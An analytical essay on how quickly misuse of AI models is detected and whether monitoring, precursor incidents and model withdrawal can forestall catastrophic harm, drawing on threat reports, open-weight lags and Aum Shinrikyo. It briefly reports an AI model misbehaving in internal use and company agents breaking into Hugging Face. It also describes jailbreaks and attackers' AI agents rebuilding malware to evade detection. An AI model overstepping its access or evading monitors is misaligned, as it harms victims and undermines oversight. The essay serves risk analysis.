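An analyst would need three kinds of data to estimate the probability that a model has been misused when no misuse has been reported. The dates on which known misuse of earlier models began and became public would replace the assumed six months. The share of the new model's use that anyone can see would replace the assumed half. The number of people using it would help to set the prior, since a model with a hundred million users gives far more people the chance to misuse it than one with a thousand.

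*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists the main fields in the AI Incident Database, which include the date of each incident, the publication date of each news report, and the alleged developer and user of the system. They do not include how many people use the system or how much of its use is visible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, while developers can collect much fuller records about their own systems.

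Missing incident data can make a technology look safer than it is, as it did with self-driving cars in California. Companies testing the cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days and state how many miles they drove. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database. The database contained no incidents in 54 percent of the months they compared, although the state had received collision reports in nearly all of those months. Some mismatch was inevitable because many collisions are too minor for the news, but an analyst who had only the database would have concluded that those months were safe.

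The mileage also helped, because it turned the count of incidents into a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or about 1.7 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile seemed to fall, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Nothing comparable exists for Fable. Anthropic's June statement described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but Anthropic wrote this three days after the release, so the number probably refers to people who could have chosen Fable rather than those who did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) described Fable 5's adoption as relatively low. If most customers stayed with other models, two months without reported misuse is even weaker evidence that the model can't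 be misused.

The visible share is the hardest of the three to find out, and Anthropic's September report gives no figure for it. A provider could estimate it by comparing what it finds with what others find independently. If outsiders discovered ten operations on its service and the provider already knew about six, that would suggest it notices about 60 percent of misuse. The true share would probably be lower, because outsiders mostly find careless attackers, whom the provider is also likely to notice.

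## The argument that late detection makes monitoring useless as a warning

The delays between misuse and discovery invite a pessimistic argument. If people learn of a misuse only months after it began, and the misuse they fear most takes less time than that, the warning will always come too late. The full argument has four premises:

1. Misuse of a model comes to light months after it starts.
2. Some capabilities can do catastrophic or irreversible harm sooner than that.
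3. No lesser misuse gives notice first.
4. Nobody can do anything effective once the signal arrives.

If all four premises are true of a harm, usage monitoring cannot warn anyone of it, although it may still catch fraudsters and help investigators afterwards. The argument depends on every premise, and a premise can be true of one harm and false of another. One premise concerns whether lesser misuses come first, which depends on how attackers work and what they try before succeeding. The other three are mostly about time, so they can be tested by comparing durations.

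### Stopping an attack and warning of a capability

Monitoring might stop an attack that is already under way. For that,

$$\text{noticing delay} + \text{response time} < \text{duration of the attack}$$

An extortionist who takes over a company's cloud systems in three hours will usually have finished before anyone reads an alert. The 2025 espionage campaign lasted longer, and Anthropic noticed it within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. That was too late for the handful of organisations already breached, but it may have been early enough to protect others.

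Monitoring might also warn people that a model has made something possible, so that they can prepare before the most dangerous user finishes. In this case one person's misuse gives the warning and somebody else's is the one to prevent. With both starting dates counted from the model's release, the condition is

$$t_{\text{first visible misuse}} + \text{noticing delay} + \text{response time} < t_{\text{worst actor starts}} + \text{time the worst actor needs}$$

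Suppose the first visible misuse happens in month 2. Noticing it takes three months and responding takes one, so the response is ready in month 6. If another group starts on something much worse in month 4 and needs four months, the response comes in time to stop it. If that group needs only a day, it finishes before anyone notices the earlier misuse.

The quick group does not always win, because it might start in month 7. If the worst actor is equally likely to start on any day of the first year, the chances of forestalling it are as follows:

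| Noticing delay | Response ready | Worst actor needs a day | Worst actor needs four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Month 6 | 50% | 83% |
| Two weeks | Month 3.5 | 71% | 100% |

These numbers are invented, and they favor monitoring because they assume that a visible misuse comes first and that the response works against everyone who has not yet finished. But the example does show that a warning can be useful even when it comes too late to stop some misuses.

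Whether the response works depends on what the actor still needs. If a group got all its help from the model in its first month and then spent three months in a laboratory, withdrawing the model in month 6 would not stop it, though a police raid that month still could. For a response that only cuts off access to the model, the right-hand side of the condition should therefore end when the actor last needs the model's help, which may be long before the harm.

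The bird flu researcher, for example, used Claude for much of the planning, so banning the account would do less to stop the later stages.

### Who has to know in time

The public usually hears of a misuse months later, but it is rarely the public that has to act. Anthropic began banning the espionage group's accounts about two months before it published, and it disrupted the oldest cases in its September 2026 report in December 2025. Using the public delay in the condition above would make the December response look nine months later than it was.

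An operation can also be discovered late but before it does much harm. Anthropic describes its disruption of the French advertising agency's fake news sites as early because the sites had not yet built an audience. The network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but the ones Anthropic found had drawn little response from real readers. It matters most to detect an influence operation before people start to believe its material, and many operations never get that far.

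Anthropic got a lead on the chikungunya project from the blocked grant application, about as early as any outsider could have.

A provider's knowledge of a dangerous use is enough only if the provider can respond to it alone. It cannot repair a hospital's software, make a vaccine or search a house. When such a response is needed, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, the delay lasts until somebody tells the people who can act. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", so some of them knew before the public did.

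With an open-weight model, there is no provider to notice first, so the premise that misuse comes to light late is much more plausible.

### How quickly different harms happen

Computer break-ins are the best evidence for the premise that harm can happen before anyone detects the misuse. Anthropic's September report summarizes the pace as breaches completed in two to three hours, with single operators handling dozens of victims at once.

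Preparing an attack can take longer than carrying it out. The Chinese-speaking hacking group in Hunan used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. An attack using one of them might take an afternoon, but the group kept sending Claude requests during that month, which gave Anthropic a chance to notice.

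A fast break-in is also rarely a catastrophe. The Russian espionage group copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. That harm is irreversible, but the country continues to function. However quickly a harm happens, it supports the argument only if it is both very large and hard to undo.

NotPetya is probably the closest thing so far to a quick catastrophe in computer security. Russian military intelligence released this destructive malware in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread to companies around the world within hours. The White House later put the damage at about 10 billion dollars. A warning was of little use once the malware was spreading. But since at least April, the attackers had been tampering with the Ukrainian company's software updates that they used to spread it, so someone could have noticed during the more than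 two months before the release.

Biological weapons, by contrast, are slow to make, and nobody can recall one that spreads from person to person. Anthropic's report gives no figures for how long the laboratory work takes, but it does give some idea of how long the planning takes. After several weeks, the bird flu researcher's plan was still in what Anthropic calls its very early phases.

Past attempts have taken longer. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and university-trained scientists, began trying to make biological weapons in 1990. In the summer of 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. Experts can work faster. A Canadian university laboratory took about half a year to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to cause serious disease in people,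 in work published in 2018.

Neither case shows how much time a group with a good AI model would need. Aum failed partly because its members lacked know-how, which a model might supply. The Canadian team already had decades of experience with related viruses. Still, both efforts took months or years, and even perfect advice from a model cannot make cells grow much faster.

| Harm | Time needed | What people can undo |
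|---|---|---|
| Sexualised image of a real person | Seconds | Little, once others have copied it |
| Break-in and data theft | Hours to days | Victims can restore systems but cannot take back the data |
| Destructive malware that spreads by itself | Hours, after weeks or months of preparation | Most of the damage, at great cost |
| Biological attack that does not spread between people | Probably months to years | Treatment can save some of those exposed |
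| Biological attack that spreads between people | Probably months to years | Nobody can recall the pathogen |

Societies thus survive most of the harms that people can carry out quickly, and the irreversible harm takes a long time to prepare. This is the main reason to doubt that the premise holds in general.

This reason is weaker when the actor starts with an advantage. The bird flu researcher's group probably had virus samples already, and the poxvirus applicant described access to high-security laboratories. A state laboratory with trained staff may need the model for only one missing step, and could finish in weeks what would take an amateur group years. The time needed may also shrink as models improve. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user meaningfully with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance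 about its current models.

### Switching off a hosted model

The premise that nothing effective can follow a warning is false for some hosted models, as events in June 2026 showed. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. The law firm Greenberg Traurig confirms in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that Anthropic announced the same day that it had cut off all customers. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m. in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

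A provider can therefore withdraw a model from all users within a day. Access returned on 1 July, after the Commerce Department relaxed the controls. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, however, the order apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. It did not follow from usage monitoring, and nobody had reported that a criminal or a spy had used the jailbreak. The episode is good evidence of how fast a provider can act under orders, but it gives little reason to think that reports of misuse would lead to such an order.

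Transformer called the decision arbitrary because there was no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. It also objected that an order issued after release disrupts customers everywhere. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review suggests that export-control law may not fit the order well. A company that refused to comply might have kept its model running while the courts decided. For planning purposes, the response time is a day if the company cooperates and unknown if it does not.

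Withdrawing a model also becomes more disruptive the longer it has been public. Fable 5 was withdrawn after three days. After a year, hospitals and software companies would have depended on it, and officials would have wanted stronger evidence before switching it off. Evidence from monitoring tends to arrive at that later stage. DW also reports that, around the time of Fable 5's withdrawal, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at launch, which takes nothing away from existing users.

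Companies mostly respond to misuse by banning accounts, which takes little effort but is easy to get around. Anthropic found that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were copying Claude's abilities through nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When it banned the accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second set. The operator of the covert platform for virologists was back within days of a ban. A ban that delays an attacker by a few days is not effective in the sense relevant to the argument, unless the attacker was short of time.

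Publishing a warning has a mixed record as well. In November 2025 Anthropic described how the state-sponsored espionage group had automated its attacks, partly so that other companies could defend themselves. In September 2026 it wrote that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Ten months' notice did not stop the spread, though we can't tell how much worse things would have been without the warning.

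Attackers can also shorten the time a defence stays effective. The Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it if they did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Defenders would then have to keep updating their response for as long as the attacks continued.

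### Six or seven months before anyone can download it

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and adding safeguards before release does not solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effect. They consider filtering dangerous topics out of the training data more promising.

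A warning from a hosted model also has to come before open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's work, includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. So whatever attackers can do with a new hosted model, they can probably do half a year later with an open-weight model that no provider monitors.

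In the example above, the response was ready in month 6. If the response is to withdraw the hosted model, it comes at most a month before anyone can download an equivalent. If noticing the dangerous use took two weeks, the response would be ready in month 3.5, two and a half to three and a half months before the equivalent.

Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026. Epoch AI's estimate implies that an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would follow about six to seven months later, between 9 December 2026 and 9 January 2027. Ten months passed between Anthropic's November 2025 threat report and its next one. If a warning had to wait for a report on that schedule, it could come after the open-weight model's release.

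Other estimates differ, and the lag has been shrinking. In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind comparable closed models. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, it warns that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be right, because models now improve a lot in a few months.

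Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models break into two simulated corporate networks. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarises a WIRED article on the results. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 percent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder exercise, which required moving from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek cost two or three dollars, compared with 17 to 46 dollars for the OpenAI model, so an attacker who can afford ten attempts instead of one may accept the weaker model.

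Test scores may also understate what open-weight models offer criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. A criminal might get more from a slightly weaker model that always answers than from a stronger one that keeps refusing.

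In June 2026, Tom Uren's newsletter article *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* presented open-weight models' catching up as the end of the argument over restricting Anthropic's strongest models. That goes too far if defenders can use the months before the others catch up. A post reproduced on the Mediafax page describes a study of 13 large American firms that got Mythos Preview in April. Their disclosures of software flaws then rose by about 120 percent relative to 267 Chinese technology firms, and by about 40 percent relative to 26 large firms outside China. Either figure suggests that half a year is long enough to find many flaws, though finding them is only part of the work.

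Attackers can learn about a flaw from its repair. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about 1,000 dollars per release. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Defenders who respond to a warning by publishing a repair therefore have to deliver it to users before someone works backwards from it to an attack.

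The lag also gives the monitoring of hosted models a use that is missing from the pessimistic argument. For about six months, a new hacking ability exists mainly in hosted models, where providers can watch how people use it. Misuse they see there is advance notice of what people will later do unseen with open-weight models. This notice can't stop the open-weight model from appearing, but it is still useful because repairing software, stockpiling medicines and checking who orders dangerous biological materials work no matter which model an attacker uses.

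### Whether to wait for evidence

The most forceful case against learning from misuse comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which predates all of these models. The paper considers outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because such disasters happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. An existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. Bostrom therefore calls the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, "unworkable". The alternative is to use foresight and be willing to pay for prevention before there is proof of the danger.

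That reasoning is sound for the disaster itself, but people can still learn from smaller events, as Bostrom does in the same paper. One of his reasons for taking engineered viruses seriously is that Australian researchers working on pest control had accidentally made a virus that killed every mouse it infected. The accident harmed no people, but it was evidence of a much worse possibility. Usage monitoring is meant to find events like that one.

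Bostrom's definition is also narrow. An attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard, but Bostrom would class it as "endurable" because humanity would recover. People could learn from such an attack, despite the terrible loss of life. The claim that there are no second chances covers only the very worst misuse, while the four-premise argument is about catastrophes in general.

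Bostrom remarks that people foresaw the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that it happened anyway. This supports the pessimists in another way, since even a timely warning can fail when the people who receive it have reasons not to act.

OpenAI has made the best-known case for learning from use. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing models step by step, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards for the next one. It argues that because AI progress is continuous, each model will be only somewhat more capable than the last, its misuse will be only somewhat worse, and society can adapt along the way. OpenAI had evidence for part of this case. After about two years of giving outsiders access to GPT-3 and its successors, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones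 it had feared most.

That finding is a good reason to monitor real use, but it is little evidence about the kinds of misuse people feared most. The people who carry those out may be few and careful, and two years without reported cases involving a weak model could not show that the fears were wrong.

The case also depends heavily on AI progress being continuous, as OpenAI partly acknowledges. It writes that in a discontinuous world, safety would mean treating today's models with more caution than their power seems to warrant. It describes its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of that older thinking. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage has a point, because OpenAI was already combining caution with learning from use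 when it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and watched for misuse between them.

Even if capabilities grow smoothly, a new kind of harm may also be much worse than the last. A biological project with ten difficult steps would still fail if a model could help with only nine of them, but would succeed with a slightly better model that could help with all ten.

OpenAI's more recent version of the argument, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), goes beyond release and observation. OpenAI describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored access to a limited group. It concludes that testing needs to be combined with close monitoring, safeguards that can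 intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back.

This warning did arrive in time, though it was about a model's own behaviour rather than a customer's misuse. The model also had few users, all inside the company, so pausing was easy. OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026, the day before it identified its own agents as the ones that had broken into Hugging Face. Whether or not the same model was involved in the break-in, limited use inside one company had not ensured that the company noticed it first.

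Anthropic's September report makes the narrower claim that early insight into dual-use biology research offers a "window of opportunity" for advocacy, policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Providers can see such work before governments do, and scientists sometimes tell a model things they hide from others. The claim is plausible because laboratory work is slow, so a plan discovered at the grant stage is probably months from producing anything.

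But a window is useful only if someone can act during it. Police can search an amateur's home but not a foreign military institute, and the governments most able to stop the chikungunya project may be the ones that support it. Outsiders can only turn to diplomacy or develop medicines and vaccines, which could take years. Anthropic does not report that any of the five projects ended because of what it found, and the chikungunya research continued.

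Anthropic does not rely on the window either, since it put stronger biological safeguards on Fable 5 before seeing anyone misuse it. In practice, both companies combine the foresight Bostrom calls for with learning from use, and they have to decide how much they can safely learn by releasing models.

Deciding whether to build on a wilderness is a similar choice, because building can be postponed but not undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about the environmental costs can reduce the expected net benefit of going ahead, even for people who are not averse to risk. An efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat. Waiting keeps both options open while people learn more, and economists call the value of that learning quasi-option value.

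Publishing a model's parameters is a choice of this kind. Suppose a developer can either publish now or offer the model as a hosted service for six months and then decide whether to publish. Publishing now has a value of 10 if the model is harmless and −30 if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 20 percent, and waiting reduces the benefit from 10 to 9. Assume that nothing terrible happens during the six months, and that the developer then publishes unless monitoring has revealed the danger.

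| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2.0 |
| Wait; monitoring would always reveal the danger | 0.8 × 9 | 7.2 |
| Wait; monitoring would reveal it half the time | 0.8 × 9 − 0.1 × 30 | 4.2 |
| Wait; monitoring would never reveal it | 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 | 1.2 |

Compared with useless monitoring, perfect monitoring adds 6 to the value of waiting, and monitoring that works half the time adds 3. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states the general rule that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If monitoring were useless, the developer in the example would do slightly better to publish at once. If the chance of danger were 30 percent instead of 20, it would do better never to publish.

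Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore fits poorly with the view that late detection makes monitoring worthless. It supports caution about irreversible steps because people can learn something while they wait. How much they learn depends on how long misuse takes to be noticed. If it takes three months, a six-month wait would reveal misuse that began in the first three months and miss anything that began later. If it takes seven months, the same wait would reveal nothing.

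## Whether smaller misuses come before catastrophic ones

The pessimistic argument depends on the assumption that no smaller misuse gives warning of a catastrophe. If this is wrong, slow detection matters less, because people could learn about a dangerous capability from someone's minor or failed use of it. Such a precursor is useful only if it happens early enough to leave time for a response, someone sees it and recognises what it is, and it reveals the capability that the catastrophe would require. A wave of AI-written scam emails, for example, is little evidence that anyone can make a virus.

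If each of these conditions held for 80 percent of catastrophes, independently of the others, all of them would hold for only about 41 percent, and only those catastrophes would come with a useful warning.

### Hacking in 2025 and 2026

AI-assisted hacking is the best evidence that precursors exist. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, in about a month. Claude helped decide which data to steal and how much ransom to ask for, and some demands reached half a million dollars. Anthropic expected this way of working to become common.

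In November Anthropic reported the state espionage campaign, whose operators left far more of the work to the model. It again predicted that the techniques would spread, partly because the operators relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. By September 2026 Anthropic was finding the same way of working in every type of actor it investigated. Some of these actors had not built their own software for directing the model, since free versions were available by then.

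This sequence meets most of the conditions. Anthropic saw the early cases, which involved the same capability as the later ones, and its forecasts were right. But other companies had a few weeks' notice at most, because the extortion report came out in August and the first confirmed attack of the espionage campaign followed around the beginning of September.

Anthropic had known about the extortion case since June. It had begun building a classifier for this kind of activity and another detection method, and in September an automated alert led it to the espionage campaign. Anthropic has not said whether the new tools raised that alert. If they did, the extortion case helped it detect the espionage campaign.

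But the misuses did not simply grow from small to large. The second was by a state-sponsored group, and later ones were by a lone hacktivist and a pair of undergraduates. Much of the misuse therefore spread from a strong actor to weaker ones. Defenders can use this pattern to anticipate what ordinary criminals will do next, but it doesn't help them against the strong actor.

More autonomy did not always mean more harm. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in its September 2026 report. None of these cases was a catastrophe. They are good evidence that one serious misuse can foreshadow another of similar severity, but they can't show whether a much worse one would also have a precursor.

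A single actor can also escalate. The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one break-in, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between 1.5 and 2.5 million dollars for it. The attacks on AI companies used similar techniques, so a defender who had studied the earlier break-ins would have had some idea of what to look for, but would not have known which companies the criminal would attack next.

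### What 832 banned accounts can show

A large sample is a better test of whether misuse escalates than case studies, which are easy to arrange into a story of escalation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysts, who work at Anthropic, selected these from all the accounts banned in that period because they had enough detail to show what the user had been doing.

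Summarising each account's activity and matching it to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the actor was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have.

The score adds these parts together, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. Adding means that a precursor, such as someone building working malware with no known victim, still gets a score even though its impact is rated zero. Multiplying would make its total zero.

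The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Requests also shifted somewhat from developing attack tools toward finding accounts inside a network and extracting data automatically, which are tasks for someone who has already broken in.

This apparent early warning of worse misuse could instead reflect a change in which attackers get caught. Suppose that attackers were evenly divided all year between low risk and medium risk or higher. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20 percent of the low-risk attackers and 10 percent of the others, so a third of the accounts it bans are medium risk or higher. In the second half, it still catches 20 percent of the low-risk attackers but catches 25 percent of the others. The share of banned accounts that are medium risk or higher rises to 56 percent, although the attackers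 have not changed.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They reasonably cite the change in requests as further evidence, but those requests come from the same banned accounts. They also write that the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing, which may well be true, but a share of selected accounts isn't enough to establish it.

The study also shows that the most dangerous actor can be hard to recognise. The group behind the espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28). The espionage group differed from the others in how it had linked ordinary steps together so that the model could carry them out by itself.

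Anthropic already knew what this group had done when it calculated the score of 100, so the score did not predict the attack. An analyst who had ranked the accounts by number of techniques before the attack would probably have looked at a different account first.

### Aum Shinrikyo

In the best-known case of missed warnings, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked or tried to attack people with biological and chemical weapons for almost five years before it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway.

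The dates below come mainly from Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999), Takahashi, Keim and colleagues' *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (2004), and the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The dates of the two sarin attacks come from *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice.

| Date | What happened | What others made of it |
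|---|---|---|
| April 1990 | Aum tried to spread botulinum toxin around government buildings in Tokyo | The authorities did not notice |
| 1 July 1993 | Aum sprayed anthrax bacteria from its building in Kameido, Tokyo | Neighbours complained of a foul smell |
| 27 June 1994 | Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto | Police suspected a local resident |
| 9 July 1994 | A strong smell spread from Aum's rural compound | Aum refused to let the police in, and they did not pursue it |
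| 20 March 1995 | Aum released sarin in the Tokyo subway | Suspicion fell on Aum within days |

Officials in Kameido could hardly have missed that something was wrong, because they received 118 complaints on 1 July alone. They had already asked to inspect the building, and Aum had refused. They collected fluid running down its walls and refrigerated it, but nobody tested it for microbes. Takahashi and colleagues write that the incident was "largely forgotten" until the police investigated Aum after the subway attack. The public did not learn what had caused the smell until May 1996, almost three years later, and a laboratory did not receive the remaining sample until November 1999.

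Aum's anthrax release at Kameido came more than 20 months before the subway attack, which was early enough to serve as a warning. The neighbours noticed it at once, but it failed as a warning because nobody recognised what it was. Even if somebody had, it would have revealed Aum's intentions better than its abilities, because the anthrax strain was harmless and Aum went on to kill people with a chemical instead.

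The Matsumoto attack was a much closer precursor. Aum used the same poison there nine months before the Tokyo subway attack, and the head of its chemical team later told police it had been a test run. The Ministry of Justice counts eight deaths and about 140 injuries. Many accounts give seven deaths because, as *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use* explains, the eighth victim died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma.

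This time people noticed the poisoning within minutes but blamed the wrong person. According to The Japan Times (2014), the police's chief suspect was Yoshiyuki Kono, a salesman who lived next to the place where Aum had parked its vehicle. Kono had been the first to call for help, at 11:09 p.m., after his wife fell unconscious. The police found chemicals at his home, but none of them could have caused the poisoning. The Japanese article *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* describes how the police's fixation on a resident hindered the search for other explanations.

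Some outsiders did better. In January 1995 Kyle Olson, the American weapons specialist who later wrote the 1999 article, concluded that terrorists had used Matsumoto as a rehearsal and that their next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway. He did not name Aum, but on 1 January the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun had reported traces of sarin in the soil near one of Aum's buildings, according to the website of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan. Taken together, Olson's conclusion and the newspaper report could have pointed to Aum about two months before the subway attack.

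According to the Japanese article, a police officer nevertheless said that nobody could have foreseen the attack. That is hard to accept, although hindsight makes the attack seem easier to foresee. People remember Olson's forecast because it came true, and nobody has counted the forecasts from that winter that did not.

The police were about to raid Aum's facilities over a kidnapping when Aum attacked, and Tokyo officers had received protective suits the week before. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Aum's leaders learned of the raid and planned the subway attack to disrupt it. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800. An adversary who learns that the authorities have understood a warning may strike sooner.

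An earlier police action had the opposite effect. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that police arrested three of Aum's leaders for land fraud in the autumn of 1990. Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992. The arrests therefore delayed that programme by more than a year, although the police did not know about the weapons programmes. One likely reason for the difference is that in 1990 Aum had no working weapon to use in response.

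Bleek concludes that failed attacks may be "harbingers of future, and potentially more successful, ones", while cautioning that Aum was a very unusual group. We can't infer from Aum how often terrorists rehearse, but the case shows that a group can fail in public for years without anyone understanding what it is trying to do.

A hosted AI model might have made those failures easier to understand. If Aum's scientists had asked a model why their anthrax hurt nobody, as the Yemeni weapons team asked Claude about its rocket test, the provider could have learned about the anthrax, which the officials in Kameido did not think to test for.

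### How nuclear regulators score near-accidents

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to learn from near misses. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each serious malfunction at a power plant came to damaging the reactor core.

Plant operators have to report such events. Analysts then use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. They take the actual failures as given and assign every other safeguard its usual chance of failing. The programme counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

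Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and one of its two emergency generators does not start. The other generator works, and nobody is hurt. If it had a 2 percent chance of failing, and the staff would then have had a 10 percent chance of not restoring power in time, the score is

$$P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{event}) = 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002$$

That is two in a thousand, so this harmless evening would count as a significant precursor.

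An event from before the programme shows why regulators wanted one. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but realised their mistake in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor saw the danger and recommended clearer instructions for operators, but the company did not send them out. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

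AI misuse could be scored the same way, though much less reliably, because attackers, unlike failing generators, choose their timing. An analyst would take a failed attack, identify the safeguards that were left, and multiply together their chances of failing. This would at least force people to say why they found a case alarming.

If two safeguards are each out of order on a random 1 percent of days, a random fault that occurs once a year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling on a day when both are out. An attacker who can see whether the safeguards are working, and is willing to wait up to a year for such a day, has about a 3.6 percent chance of getting one. That is roughly 360 times as high, with the same safeguards.

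Attackers also learn from their failures, as Aum did when it turned from biological weapons to sarin. In industry, by contrast, only the people trying to prevent the next accident learn from a failure such as a stuck valve. Attackers don't report their near misses, so nobody knows how many there have been.

The method has a further problem with actors who need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the group keeps trying until one does, then

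$$\text{expected failures before the first success} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A group with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt will fail nine times on average before it succeeds. With a 50 percent chance, it will fail once on average, and half of such groups will succeed on their first attempt. So a model that makes attackers more competent also removes some of the failures that would have given them away.

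### Two models with the same abilities

Suppose two models are equally good at running destructive attacks on hospitals and power grids. Model A is available to the public, and 200 petty criminals use it for extortion. A single group that is willing to wait steals Model B before its release, and nobody else outside the developer has it.

If each of the 200 criminals has a 2 percent chance per month of making a mistake that reveals what the model can do, the chance that at least one of them does so within a month is about 98 percent. If the patient group also has a 2 percent chance per month, the chance that it makes such a mistake within six months is only about 11 percent. For a more careful group, with a 0.5 percent chance per month, the chance over six months is about 3 percent.

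Smaller misuses therefore provide warning for Model A but almost certainly not for Model B, although the two models are equally dangerous. Any warning about Model B would most likely come from the developer's own tests. The example is plausible because the criminal who attacked thirty AI companies was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model.

This is a poor argument for releasing dangerous models widely. The patient group can use Model A too, and its requests will be harder to find among those of 200 extortionists. If the group needs only a week, it may finish before any of the extortionists makes a mistake.

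The result also depends on what the models are good at. Extortionists break into hospitals because it pays, so they reveal an ability that somebody else could use to do far more damage. If the dangerous ability were engineering a biological virus, the 200 criminals would have no reason to try it, and Model A could be public for years without any of them revealing it.

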